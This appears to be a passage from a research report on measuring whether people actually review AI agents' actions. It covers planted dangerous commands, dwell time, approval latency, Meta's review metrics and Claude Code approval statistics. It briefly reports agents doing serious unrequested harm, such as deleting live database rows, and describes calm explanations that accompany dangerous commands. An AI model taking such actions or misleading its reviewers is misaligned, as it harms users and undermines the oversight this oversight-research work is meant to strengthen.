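These misses occur partly because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the effect mainly to this stricter standard, known as the decision criterion, and not to a reduced ability to tell targets from other items.

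When dangerous commands are rare, even a reviewer who reads every word has reason to require stronger evidence before blocking one. Suppose a command has a suspicious feature that is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. If 34% of all commands are dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is about 84%. If only 1% are, the chance is about 9%, and approving it will usually do no harm, though 9% is still too high if the command could destroy a live database. Requiring less evidence raises both catches and false alarms, which fits the game, where players caught most threats but also blocked many harmless commands.

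Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most missed rare targets to wandering thoughts.

However, reviewing a command is more like categorizing a single item than searching a picture. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people categorized items without feedback and applied a category more broadly as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who did this would block more commands as threats became rarer. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests the opposite happened, but nobody has varied the frequency of dangerous permission prompts while keeping everything else the same.

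More frequent threats don't guarantee more blocking either. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the group to decide on the other ten. Seven of those ten were overreach, but this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions. If people approve an action because they like it, seeing more such actions won't change their decision.

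Expecting a threat in the next few prompts also seems to differ from knowing that agents can be dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who were aware of incidents involving agents had 2.8 times the odds of often approving actions without close review (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. For most types of action, developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than others did.

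### How many planted items it takes to judge one person

Anthropic's design gives a fairly precise average for a large group but almost no information about any individual. A tester who blocked the one planted command may be very careful or may have been lucky.

Suppose a team plants 20 dangerous commands among a developer's prompts, and she blocks three. Her catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The team can conclude that she catches fewer than half, but not whether she misses nearly everything or catches a third. More planted items narrow the interval slowly:

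| Planted | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3% to 38% |
| 40 | 6 | 6% to 30% |
| 100 | 15 | 9% to 24% |
| 200 | 30 | 10% to 21% |

To show that she falls short of a 30% standard when her true rate is 15%, the team needs about 64 planted items for an 80% chance of success. At one planted item in every 50 prompts, that takes 3,200 prompts, or 80 working days for someone who answers 40 a day. By then her habits or the agent may have changed. Planting items more often would give an answer sooner, but threats would no longer be rare, so the result would be a poorer guide to how she normally reviews.

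A false alarm rate is much easier to estimate than a catch rate because almost every ordinary prompt is harmless. A team can pool planted items across people to estimate its average catch rate. However, 200 items spread over 20 developers give a less precise estimate than one item each for 200 developers, because a careless person tends to miss most of the items they get.

### Whether planting items changes how people review

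Planted items can also make people better at finding the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment with 81 students, the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. Students then found 74.4% of the targets on the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%.

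Most of the improvement was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Students found 78.9% of those targets, compared with 70.5% without planting. For the other letter, the increase from 66.9% to 69.9% could easily have been chance. Eye tracking in a related experiment may explain the difference, because students' eyes went more readily to items that resembled the frequently planted letter, but they didn't inspect more items overall.

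If commands work the same way, a team that mostly plants destructive commands could make its developers better at spotting those but not data leaks. Their catch rate on planted items would then overstate how well they catch other threats.

Airports already plant fake threats in screeners' routine work. Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require, adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells screeners when they have spotted it. It also tracks each screener's performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system.

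Planting may not be the best way to catch more threats, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

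Some simpler remedies haven't worked either. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people didn't search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets when an eye tracker showed them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. A tool that warns reviewers about unviewed lines might fail in the same way.

Among programmers, learning about missed faults may have a larger effect. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults that people fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. One participant said the results made him suspect "a trap", so he checked more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may also explain part of the increase.

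The extra care may not last. When a hidden fault came directly after a task with an obvious failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they did a task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 cases. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A planted command surprises each person only once. After that, the reviewer may look harder for threats, or may approve a real one, assuming it is another test. A team that wants to know how people normally review should plant one command per person, tell nobody the results until the end, and report only the group's average. If the team also wants to judge individuals or calibrate measures based on logs, it needs to plant several commands per person and should compare each person's catch rate on the first few with the rate on later ones. A rising catch rate would suggest that the planting, or practice,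 is changing how people review.

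## Usage records: time on diffs, approval rates and approval latency

A team can plant only a few dangerous commands, but its software can record every review and approval. These records contain only times and clicks, so measuring attention from them requires assumptions about what people did between clicks.

### Dwell time without a camera

A review tool can estimate dwell time with a clock that starts when the page with the diff opens. The clock pauses when another window comes to the front, since the person is presumably working there instead. Scrolling, typing and mouse movements show that someone is still at the computer, so the clock also pauses if none of these happens for a set period, called the idle cut-off. It restarts at the next one.

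Suppose a reviewer opens a diff and approves it 14 minutes and 40 seconds later. The table shows how many of those seconds would count under each of four cut-offs. All the numbers are invented.

| What the reviewer does | Actual length | 30 s cut-off | 1 min cut-off | 5 min cut-off | 10 min cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, scrolling every 30 seconds or less | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Studies one function without touching anything | 150 | 30 | 60 | 150 | 150 |
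| Scrolls on | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Answers a message in another window | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns and scrolls | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gets coffee, leaving the diff open | 480 | 30 | 60 | 300 | 480 |
| Reads the end and approves | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 880 | 190 | 250 | 580 | 760 |

The reviewer looked at the diff for 280 seconds. The estimates range from 190 to 760 seconds, depending only on the cut-off. The one-minute cut-off comes closest, but only because it misses 90 seconds of reading and counts 60 seconds of the coffee break, and these errors nearly cancel out.

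A short cut-off undercounts review time most for people who study difficult code without moving the mouse. This matters because in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent more of their time not typing in the tasks where they found the fault. A long cut-off counts coffee breaks as review time. A tool could also discard any gap longer than the cut-off instead of counting the first part of it. That rule would give exactly 280 seconds here with a five-minute cut-off, but only 130 with a one-minute cut-off.

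Dwell times from two tools with different rules therefore aren't comparable. Comparisons within one tool are safer, as long as people's habits stay the same.

Scroll positions show which lines were on the screen and when. But if 40 lines stay on the screen for 20 seconds, the log can't show which of them the reviewer read.

### Checking the records against video

Meta has compared time records of this kind with screen recordings. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes Diff Authoring Time, Meta's measure of how long engineers actively work on a change. The operating system records which application is in front and whether anyone is using the mouse or keyboard. The software then assigns each stretch of editing to the next commit (a saved version of the code) and so to the diff that commit belongs to. If an engineer edits from 10:00 to 10:30 and then commits, that half hour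 counts towards the diff. Editing that never ends in a commit doesn't count. A looser rule adds a few minutes of work in related tools just before the matched editing.

Only one application can be in front at a time, so one person's time on two diffs can't overlap. A measure of attention to agents should also count each minute of a person's time only once. Someone who keeps five agent windows open for an hour has one hour of attention to divide among them, but a measure based on open windows would count five hours.

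To test the measure, researchers recorded engineers' screens while they worked on about 20 diffs, from the first edit to the final merge. They wrote down what each engineer did and compared this with the automatic record second by second. Beller and colleagues report an average accuracy of over 90%, with the automatic figure within 5% of the true one on average. Some engineers switched applications in less than a second, too fast for the people transcribing the video to keep up. When they rewatched the disputed parts, the automatic record was often right.

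The researchers also used the recordings to adjust the idle cut-off and other settings. If they measured accuracy on the same diffs, the accuracy figure will be somewhat too high. As a second check, they asked engineers to estimate the time they had spent on 968 diffs. The estimates were slightly higher than the automatic figures, which is expected because the automatic measure leaves out time spent at whiteboards and in meetings.

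This is good evidence that telemetry (automatic usage records) can show which change someone was working on, but weaker evidence about review. Writing code produces a steady stream of key presses, whereas a reviewer may read for minutes without pressing a key, so the measured time depends much more on the idle cut-off. A screen recording also can't show where the engineer was looking.

A few extreme values can distort an average. If 99 diffs take five minutes each and someone leaves one open for 60 hours over a weekend, the mean is 41 minutes. Beller and colleagues limit this effect by replacing the longest 1% of times with the value at the 99th percentile before taking the mean.

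### Eyeball Time

Meta first used looking time to check that its efforts to speed up code review did not harm the reviews. In early 2021, the median diff waited a few hours for review, but the slowest quarter took up to a day. Engineers whose slowest reviews took longest were the least satisfied with the process. Meta therefore set out to reduce what it calls Time In Review, the total time a diff spends waiting for a reviewer to act, excluding the time the author spends reworking the code.

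The easiest way to shorten that wait is to approve diffs without reading them. In 2022, Meta described Eyeball Time, a second measure meant to guard against this. It is the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff, and Meta expected it to fall if rubber-stamping increased.

Suppose an engineer submits a diff at 10:00. The reviewer opens it at 15:00, looks at it for six minutes and asks for a change. The engineer sends a new version at 17:00, and at 17:30 the reviewer looks at it for two minutes and accepts it. Time In Review is 5 hours and 38 minutes, and Eyeball Time is 8 minutes. If the reviewer had spent only 30 seconds in total on the two versions, Time In Review would have fallen by about 2% and Eyeball Time by 94%. Elapsed time therefore contains almost no information about how carefully people review. A reminder that got the reviewer to open the diff at 11:00 instead of 15:00 would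 cut four hours from Time In Review and leave Eyeball Time unchanged.

Meta tried such reminders, and average Time In Review fell by 7%. Another feature offered reviewers the next diff as soon as they finished one, and the number of review actions per day rose by 17%. The second result needs a guard metric, since people who move quickly from one diff to the next may also read each one less closely. Meta's announcement doesn't give the Eyeball Time figures for either feature.

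Average Eyeball Time can miss a small amount of rubber-stamping. If 5% of reviews drop from eight minutes to ten seconds, the average falls by about 5%, and slightly longer reviews elsewhere can offset that decrease. The share of reviews below some minimum time per line would be more sensitive to rubber-stamping.

### A trial in which people looked for longer

Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, used the same measure to check that a Meta tool didn't slow reviewers down. The tool reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch to resolve it, which the code's author can accept instead of writing one. The researchers ran randomised trials before releasing the tool widely. They defined "eyeball time" as time spent on the diff's review page, so it doesn't track where reviewers look.

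The first trial ran in October and November 2024, and reviewers could see the patches. In the second, which began in late November, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, but they could still open them. Each figure is the change from reviews without AI patches.

| Measure | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent looking | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
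| Time In Review | +5.5% (p = 0.03) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time from submission to close | +3.0% (p = 0.10) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

(The paper's running text gives the rise in looking time as 5.5%, but with the same p-value as Time In Review, so this is probably a copying error.)

Reviewers said they felt they had to check any AI patch before accepting the diff, so at least part of the extra time went to reviewing AI-written code. Meta classed the increase as a regression, which makes sense for a tool meant to save time, especially if the author is going to check the patch anyway. But someone using Eyeball Time to guard against rubber-stamping would have welcomed the same increase.

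A change in looking time is therefore hard to judge without knowing what people were looking at and whether looking at it helped. Maddila and colleagues don't report whether reviewers in the first trial caught more bad patches. Code authors applied about the same share of patches in both trials (10.7% and 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change), so there is no sign that reviewers' extra checking made authors less likely to apply them.

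The second trial found a change of 1.2% with a p-value of 0.66, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −4% to +7%. Collapsing the patches probably removed most of the extra looking, but this result can't rule out an increase as large as the one in the first trial.

### More code for each reviewer

Since then, the amount of code has grown much faster than the time available to review it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in diffs to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

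If both figures apply to the same diffs, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines (2.059 × 1.51). If reviewers still spend eight minutes on the average diff, Eyeball Time hasn't changed and the 2022 guard would give no warning, even though the time per line has fallen by more than half. To spend as long on each line as before, reviewers would need about three times as many hours. Teams that use Eyeball Time as a guard should divide it by the number of changed lines, or at least compare diffs of similar size.

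Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some diffs automatically if their predicted risk is low and a language model finds no problem. It has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted these diffs a third as often as others, but RADAR accepts only diffs that look safe, so the lower rate doesn't show that it reviews better than people do.

Automatic approval also complicates the time records. A diff that RADAR merges without human review has no Eyeball Time because company policy didn't require any, and a team that included these diffs in its average would mistake them for rubber-stamped ones. The diffs left for people are also riskier than before, so reviewers ought to spend longer on each line. If time per line stays flat, they may not be reviewing carefully enough.

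A company outside Meta saw similar pressure. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

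| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Among pull requests that got any human review, the share without a written comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. Silent approvals look stable in the last row because fewer pull requests got any human review.

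The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. You would expect this if people have a fixed amount of time for close review and approve the rest quickly. However, approving without comment doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was careless. By the end of the study, an AI reviewer had often commented first and may have already made the points a person would have made.

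He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is compatible with the overall decline, because comments can become rarer on all pull requests while AI-written ones still get slightly more than the rest. The labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but that time includes nights, meetings and rework, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer looking at them.

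The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that neither measure would detect slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

### What users of agents approve

The most detailed public figures for agents come from Anthropic. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a figure from August 2026, or 93% according to an earlier Anthropic post. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

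As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking for approval. Some of these rules are very broad. One that allows every command beginning with `python`, for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules like the `python` one, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those who wrote a rule. Nearly half of users have a very broad rule under the first reading, and about a quarter under the second.

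At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of internal Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`.

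These settings affect what an approval rate means. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that would normally need permission. A broad rule allows 700 of them without a prompt, and the user approves 291 of the other 300. The approval rate for prompts is 97%, but 99.1% of the actions went ahead, and the user had a chance to consider only 30% of them.

The unit of approval also differs between products. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of 15 agent systems request approval for single commands or calls. Others request it only when an action would leave the sandbox, and the coding agent Devin requests it for a plan and later for a pull request. Approval counts and rates therefore can't be compared directly across products.

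### Reflexive clicking or harmless requests

Anthropic suspects that reflexive clicking explains much of the 97%. Agent users in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. In Anthropic's test, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command, which also supports this explanation.

Another explanation for high approval rates is that nearly all requests are harmless. Automated reviewers provide some evidence for this, since they process every request and don't get tired. In an illustrative example from OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have left the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. Yet in tests with artificial cases, the same reviewer blocked about 90% of actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. A careful person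 might also have approved about 99% of the 720 requests.

The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The approval rate is then

1 − pc − (1 − p)f.

Anthropic's figure fixes the total at 97% but leaves p, c and f unknown. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous:

| Dangerous requests blocked, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, of 990 | Approval rate |
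|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 97% |
| 5 | 25 | 97% |
| 10 | 20 | 97% |

The first group misses every dangerous command, while the last group catches all of them. Otherwise the groups differ only in their false alarm rate, which falls from 3.0% in the first to 2.0% in the last. People can easily differ by that much in how often they reject a harmless command because they would have done the job another way.

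An approval rate can at best set an upper limit on the catch rate. If 10% of requests are dangerous and people reject 3% of all requests, they catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. But if less than 3% of requests are dangerous, as is probably the case, the same approval rate sets no limit, because the rejected requests could include every dangerous one.

The drop in rejections from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two posts is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer objectionable requests. The group still using manual approval may also have changed, since others had moved to auto mode.

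Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, and the rate does show that users don't approve everything by habit. But a plan contains many decisions. If a plan has 16 steps and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject plans 13 times as often as commands while paying the same attention to each step. They may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, which rarely happens with a test command.

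Anthropic also has records that come closer to measuring harm. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

If a person approved each of those harmful actions, that would be stronger evidence of poor review than any approval rate, but a standing rule may have allowed some of them. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones there will be lower even if just as much serious harm occurs. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

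### Approval latency and opened outputs

Approval latency could show, as approval rates can't, that a user approved something without reading it, because nobody can read a long command in half a second. But no company appears to have published how long users take to answer permission prompts, or how often they open the tool outputs that an agent's interface collapses. The closest figures come from artificial settings, such as the roughly eight seconds per decision in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant.

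Latency is also easy to misread because it can include time the user spent away from the prompt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five harnesses it tested (the software that runs a model as an agent) wait indefinitely for an answer, so a latency of 40 minutes may mean that the user was away from the computer. Suppose a prompt appears at 14:00:00 while the developer is working in another window. She returns at 14:06:10, expands the full command three seconds later and approves it at 14:06:21. The latency is 6 minutes and 21 seconds, but the prompt was in front of her for 11 seconds and the full command for only 8.

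Approval latency can overstate review time when several requests are open at once. If three appear together and the user answers one every five seconds, the third has a latency of 15 seconds although the user spent only five on it. Very short latencies can come from accidental approvals, for example when someone typing a message presses Enter just as a prompt appears.

To measure these things properly, a product would have to record more than the decision:

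| Event to record | Details needed | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A request appears | Time, exact text shown, device, and whether the whole command fitted on the screen | Start of the approval latency |
| The window gains or loses focus, or the screen locks | Time | Separating reading from absence |
| The person scrolls, types or moves the mouse | Time, but not what the person typed | Applying an idle cut-off and finding accidental key presses |
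| The person opens or closes a command, diff or tool output | Time, and which part was visible | Coverage, and the share of outputs opened |
| Someone or something decides | Time, verdict, and whether a person, a rule or a model decided | Approval rates that cover only human decisions |
| The agent or user withdraws a request | Time | Excluding requests that nobody answered |
| An action starts and finishes | Time, type of action, and whether anyone can undo it | Unobserved intervals, and whether the person looked before the action took effect |
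| Someone changes a rule or permission mode | Time, old setting and new setting | Comparing periods in which the agent asked about the same things |

The exact text the user saw matters because the agent often writes the description itself, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command. A researcher who later reads only the command would be judging different text. A long command may also run past the edge of the prompt, so the user could read everything on the screen and still miss the dangerous part.

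It is easier to record whether a user opened an output than whether they read it, because opening it takes a click. But a short result may appear in full without a click, so the product also needs to record which results it collapsed. Otherwise, a user who reads every short result on the screen would seem to have skipped them all.

Records this detailed also allow an employer to monitor its staff closely. Meta's access rules prevent anyone from using Diff Authoring Time in performance reviews. Such a rule also has a practical purpose, since reviewers who knew their dwell time counted could inflate it by leaving a diff open and moving the mouse now and then.

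## Can logs alone separate rubber stamps from careful review?

Logs can show that some approvals came too quickly for anyone to have read the request. They can't show that a slower approval was careful, because the reviewer may have spent the extra time on something other than reading. How much a team can learn from its logs depends on how often careless approvals are slow and on what else the software records.

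### The parts of approval latency

Before approving a prompt carefully, a person has to notice it, read it, decide and press a key. The person may also be away from the screen for part of that time, or looking at something else. If N, R, D, C and A stand for these five times, the approval latency is

L = N + R + D + C + A.

The log usually gives only the total. Suppose three developers each approve the same command after 12 seconds. These numbers are invented:

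| What the developer does | Notice | Read | Decide | Click | Away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the command and thinks about the address in it | 0.5 s | 7 s | 4 s | 0.5 s | 0 s | 12 s |
| Reads it, doesn't understand it, hesitates and approves | 0.5 s | 4 s | 7 s | 0.5 s | 0 s | 12 s |
| Looks at a phone, then approves without reading | 0.5 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0.5 s | 11 s | 12 s |

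A record of which window was in front wouldn't reveal the phone.

Waiting can account for most of the time a pull request is open. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, studied about 570,000 code reviews and found delays both before the first response and after acceptance. They estimate that, on one of the two review platforms, cutting the delay after acceptance, when nobody is reviewing the code, could speed up reviews by 29% to 63%.

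Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022), in *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, tried to predict how long changes at Meta would spend in review. The best predictor was the day of the week, because changes submitted near the weekend often waited until Monday. The size of the change added little to the prediction, although larger changes would clearly take longer if elapsed time mostly reflected reading. For diffs, then, a reading speed is only worth comparing with the time when the page is open and active.

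### The minimum-reading-time test

None of the five times can be negative, so the reading time can't be longer than the approval latency. If an item takes at least r seconds to read and the person approves it in less, they can't have read all of it in that time. If they take longer than r, we can't tell whether they read it, as the example of the developer with the phone shows.

To use the test, a team needs a value for r. Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The command `redis-cli -h live-db.shop.internal FLUSHDB`, which empties a live database, has six words if you count the parts of the address separately. A 200-line diff with five words to a line has 1,000. The table also uses reading times from the eye-tracking experiments on code and the 200-lines-an-hour standard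 for code review.

| Basis for the estimate | Six-word command | 200-line diff |
|---|---|---|
| Fast prose reading, 300 words a minute | 1.2 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Average prose reading, 238 words a minute | 1.5 s | 4 min 12 s |
| Al Madi's students using Copilot, 0.585 s per token | 3.5 s | 9 min 45 s |
| Two segments in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 1 to 2.5 s per line | – | 3 min 20 s to 8 min 20 s |
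| Review standard of 200 lines an hour | – | 1 hour |

People skim and skip words, so none of these is a true minimum. Eye movements set a stricter limit. If a fixation lasts at least 0.2 seconds and covers three lines of code, a person needs 67 fixations, or about 13 seconds, to look at every part of a 200-line diff. Someone who approves it in ten seconds has certainly skipped some of it. But understanding most diffs of that length takes far longer than 13 seconds, so a threshold that low would miss nearly all hasty reviews.

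A threshold of 3 minutes and 20 seconds would flag many more reviews, including some by people who had good reason to skim, for example because all 200 lines replaced one function name with another. Raising the threshold catches more careless reviews but makes each flag weaker evidence of carelessness.

An expert might need only two or three fixations, or about half a second, to read the database command. Noticing the prompt and pressing a key takes perhaps another half second, so someone who approves the command in under one second is very unlikely to have read all of it.

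### Familiar commands and earlier reading

A developer who approves `npm test` in half a second may have recognised it in a single fixation. Another developer may have read a command in the agent's plan, or watched the agent write it, before the prompt appeared. Neither approval is necessarily a rubber stamp, even though both fail the test.

However, people may remember what kind of request they saw and forget the details. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert the first time and later dismissing it because "I know what this alert is about". The clinician added that by the next day you would have forgotten which drugs it mentioned. Similarly, a developer who has approved the database command forty times with a test address could easily approve it again when the address is the live one.

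A logging tool could exempt an approval only if the same person has already had exactly the same text on screen long enough to read it. For a command like `python cleanup.py`, the tool would also need to check that the files it runs haven't changed, because the agent may have edited them since the last approval.

### Rapid guessing in tests

Educational researchers have used response times in a similar way for decades. Schnipke and Scrams studied timed multiple-choice tests and found that many people began answering very quickly as time ran out. These quick answers were right about as often as random guesses. Wise and Kong (2005) then found rapid guessing throughout tests that had no time pressure but also no consequences for the test takers. They scored each person's effort as the share of questions on which the person spent long enough to make a real attempt.

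Rios and Deng distinguish three kinds of threshold. Some use no data, such as an arbitrary time limit, some use the distribution of response times, and some also use accuracy. If a graph of the times has two humps, researchers can put the threshold in the dip between them, but some questions produce no dip. With accuracy data, they can look for the longest response time at or below which people scored no better than chance, which is 25% on a question with four options.

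Accuracy is a stronger check than any available for ordinary approvals, because every test question has a known right answer. It still works better for groups of answers than for single ones. A set of quick answers can be right 25% of the time even if a few people knew the material. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (2026) describes misclassifying some answers as inevitable, because people who are trying and people who aren't have overlapping response times.

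### Alerts that doctors close within seconds

Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts that they must answer or close before continuing, much as a permission prompt interrupts a developer. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) used log files to calculate how long 25,965 alerts stayed open. The median was 8 seconds and the longest was 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes. Dwell time measured this way is a latency, since it includes any time the doctor spent elsewhere.

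Two larger studies counted how many alerts doctors closed within a few seconds. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.2 million alerts of many kinds at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. It excluded alerts left open for more than ten minutes, on the assumption that the doctor had moved on to something else. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 66,049 appearances of a single alert in Singapore, a reminder to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter.

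| Closed in under | Duke, hospital patients | Duke, outpatients | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | not reported | not reported | 13% |
| 2 s | 26% | 9% | 57% |
| 3 s | 67% | 39% | 73% |
| 4 s | 80% | 62% | not reported |

Small changes in the threshold greatly change how many alerts count as unread. At Duke, a quarter of the alerts for hospital patients would count as unread with a two-second limit, and two-thirds would with a three-second limit.

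Elias and colleagues didn't check their times against patient outcomes or any direct sign of reading. They suspect that doctors closed many alerts without reading them, but concede that some may have understood a familiar alert very quickly. Doctors kept safety alerts open longer than other kinds (a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6). This could mean they paid more attention to important messages, but safety alerts were also rarer, probably harder to interpret, and more likely to require typing or a change to an order.

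The Singapore alert shows why earlier reading matters. It displayed an 18-word guideline, which takes about 3.6 seconds to read even at 300 words a minute. Doctors closed nearly three-quarters of the alerts faster than that. But the alert came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone dealt with it, and the average doctor saw it 85 times. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds the first time, which is long enough to read the guideline, and 2.4 seconds by the 60th time. A doctor who closed it then could have known exactly what it said, but the log can't show whether the doctor thought about that patient's catheter.

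Wang and colleagues compared their one-, two- and three-second thresholds with a calculated measure of habit. Each doctor's habit strength, H, starts at zero and changes after every alert:

H(next) = H + α(a − H).

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Doctors with stronger habits were more likely to dismiss the next alert within each of the three time limits.

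This is weak support for the thresholds, because habit strength is calculated from the same log and depends only on earlier dismissals. A doctor who carefully decides every day that a patient still needs the catheter, and then dismisses the alert, gets the same score as one who dismisses it without thinking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, also warns against treating an override as a sign of inattention, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason for overriding it.

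### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents. Software called PXDX compared each test or procedure with the diagnosis and flagged mismatches, and a doctor then signed off on the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

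Batches make the time per item hard to interpret. If a doctor signs 50 denials at once, there is no separate time for each claim, only an average. An average of 1.2 seconds could hide large differences between claims. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim in every 100 and 0.6 seconds on each of the others would have the same average.

Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records. If so, the doctors couldn't have reviewed those records, however long they took. A log of which files a reviewer opened can therefore be stronger evidence than how long the review took.

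In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a proposed class action, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. If the average is right, doctors had too little time to read all of that for most claims, although they may have already known many of the policies. The court dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the case was still in discovery in August 2026, with a trial scheduled for November 2027.

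Nobody appears to have tested whether the fastest denials were wrong more often. ProPublica described a denial of a $350 blood test that an outside reviewer overturned, but that is a single case. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee chair's statement that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. But those denials were for requests for approval before treatment, not PXDX claims, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

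### A worked example with two kinds of approval

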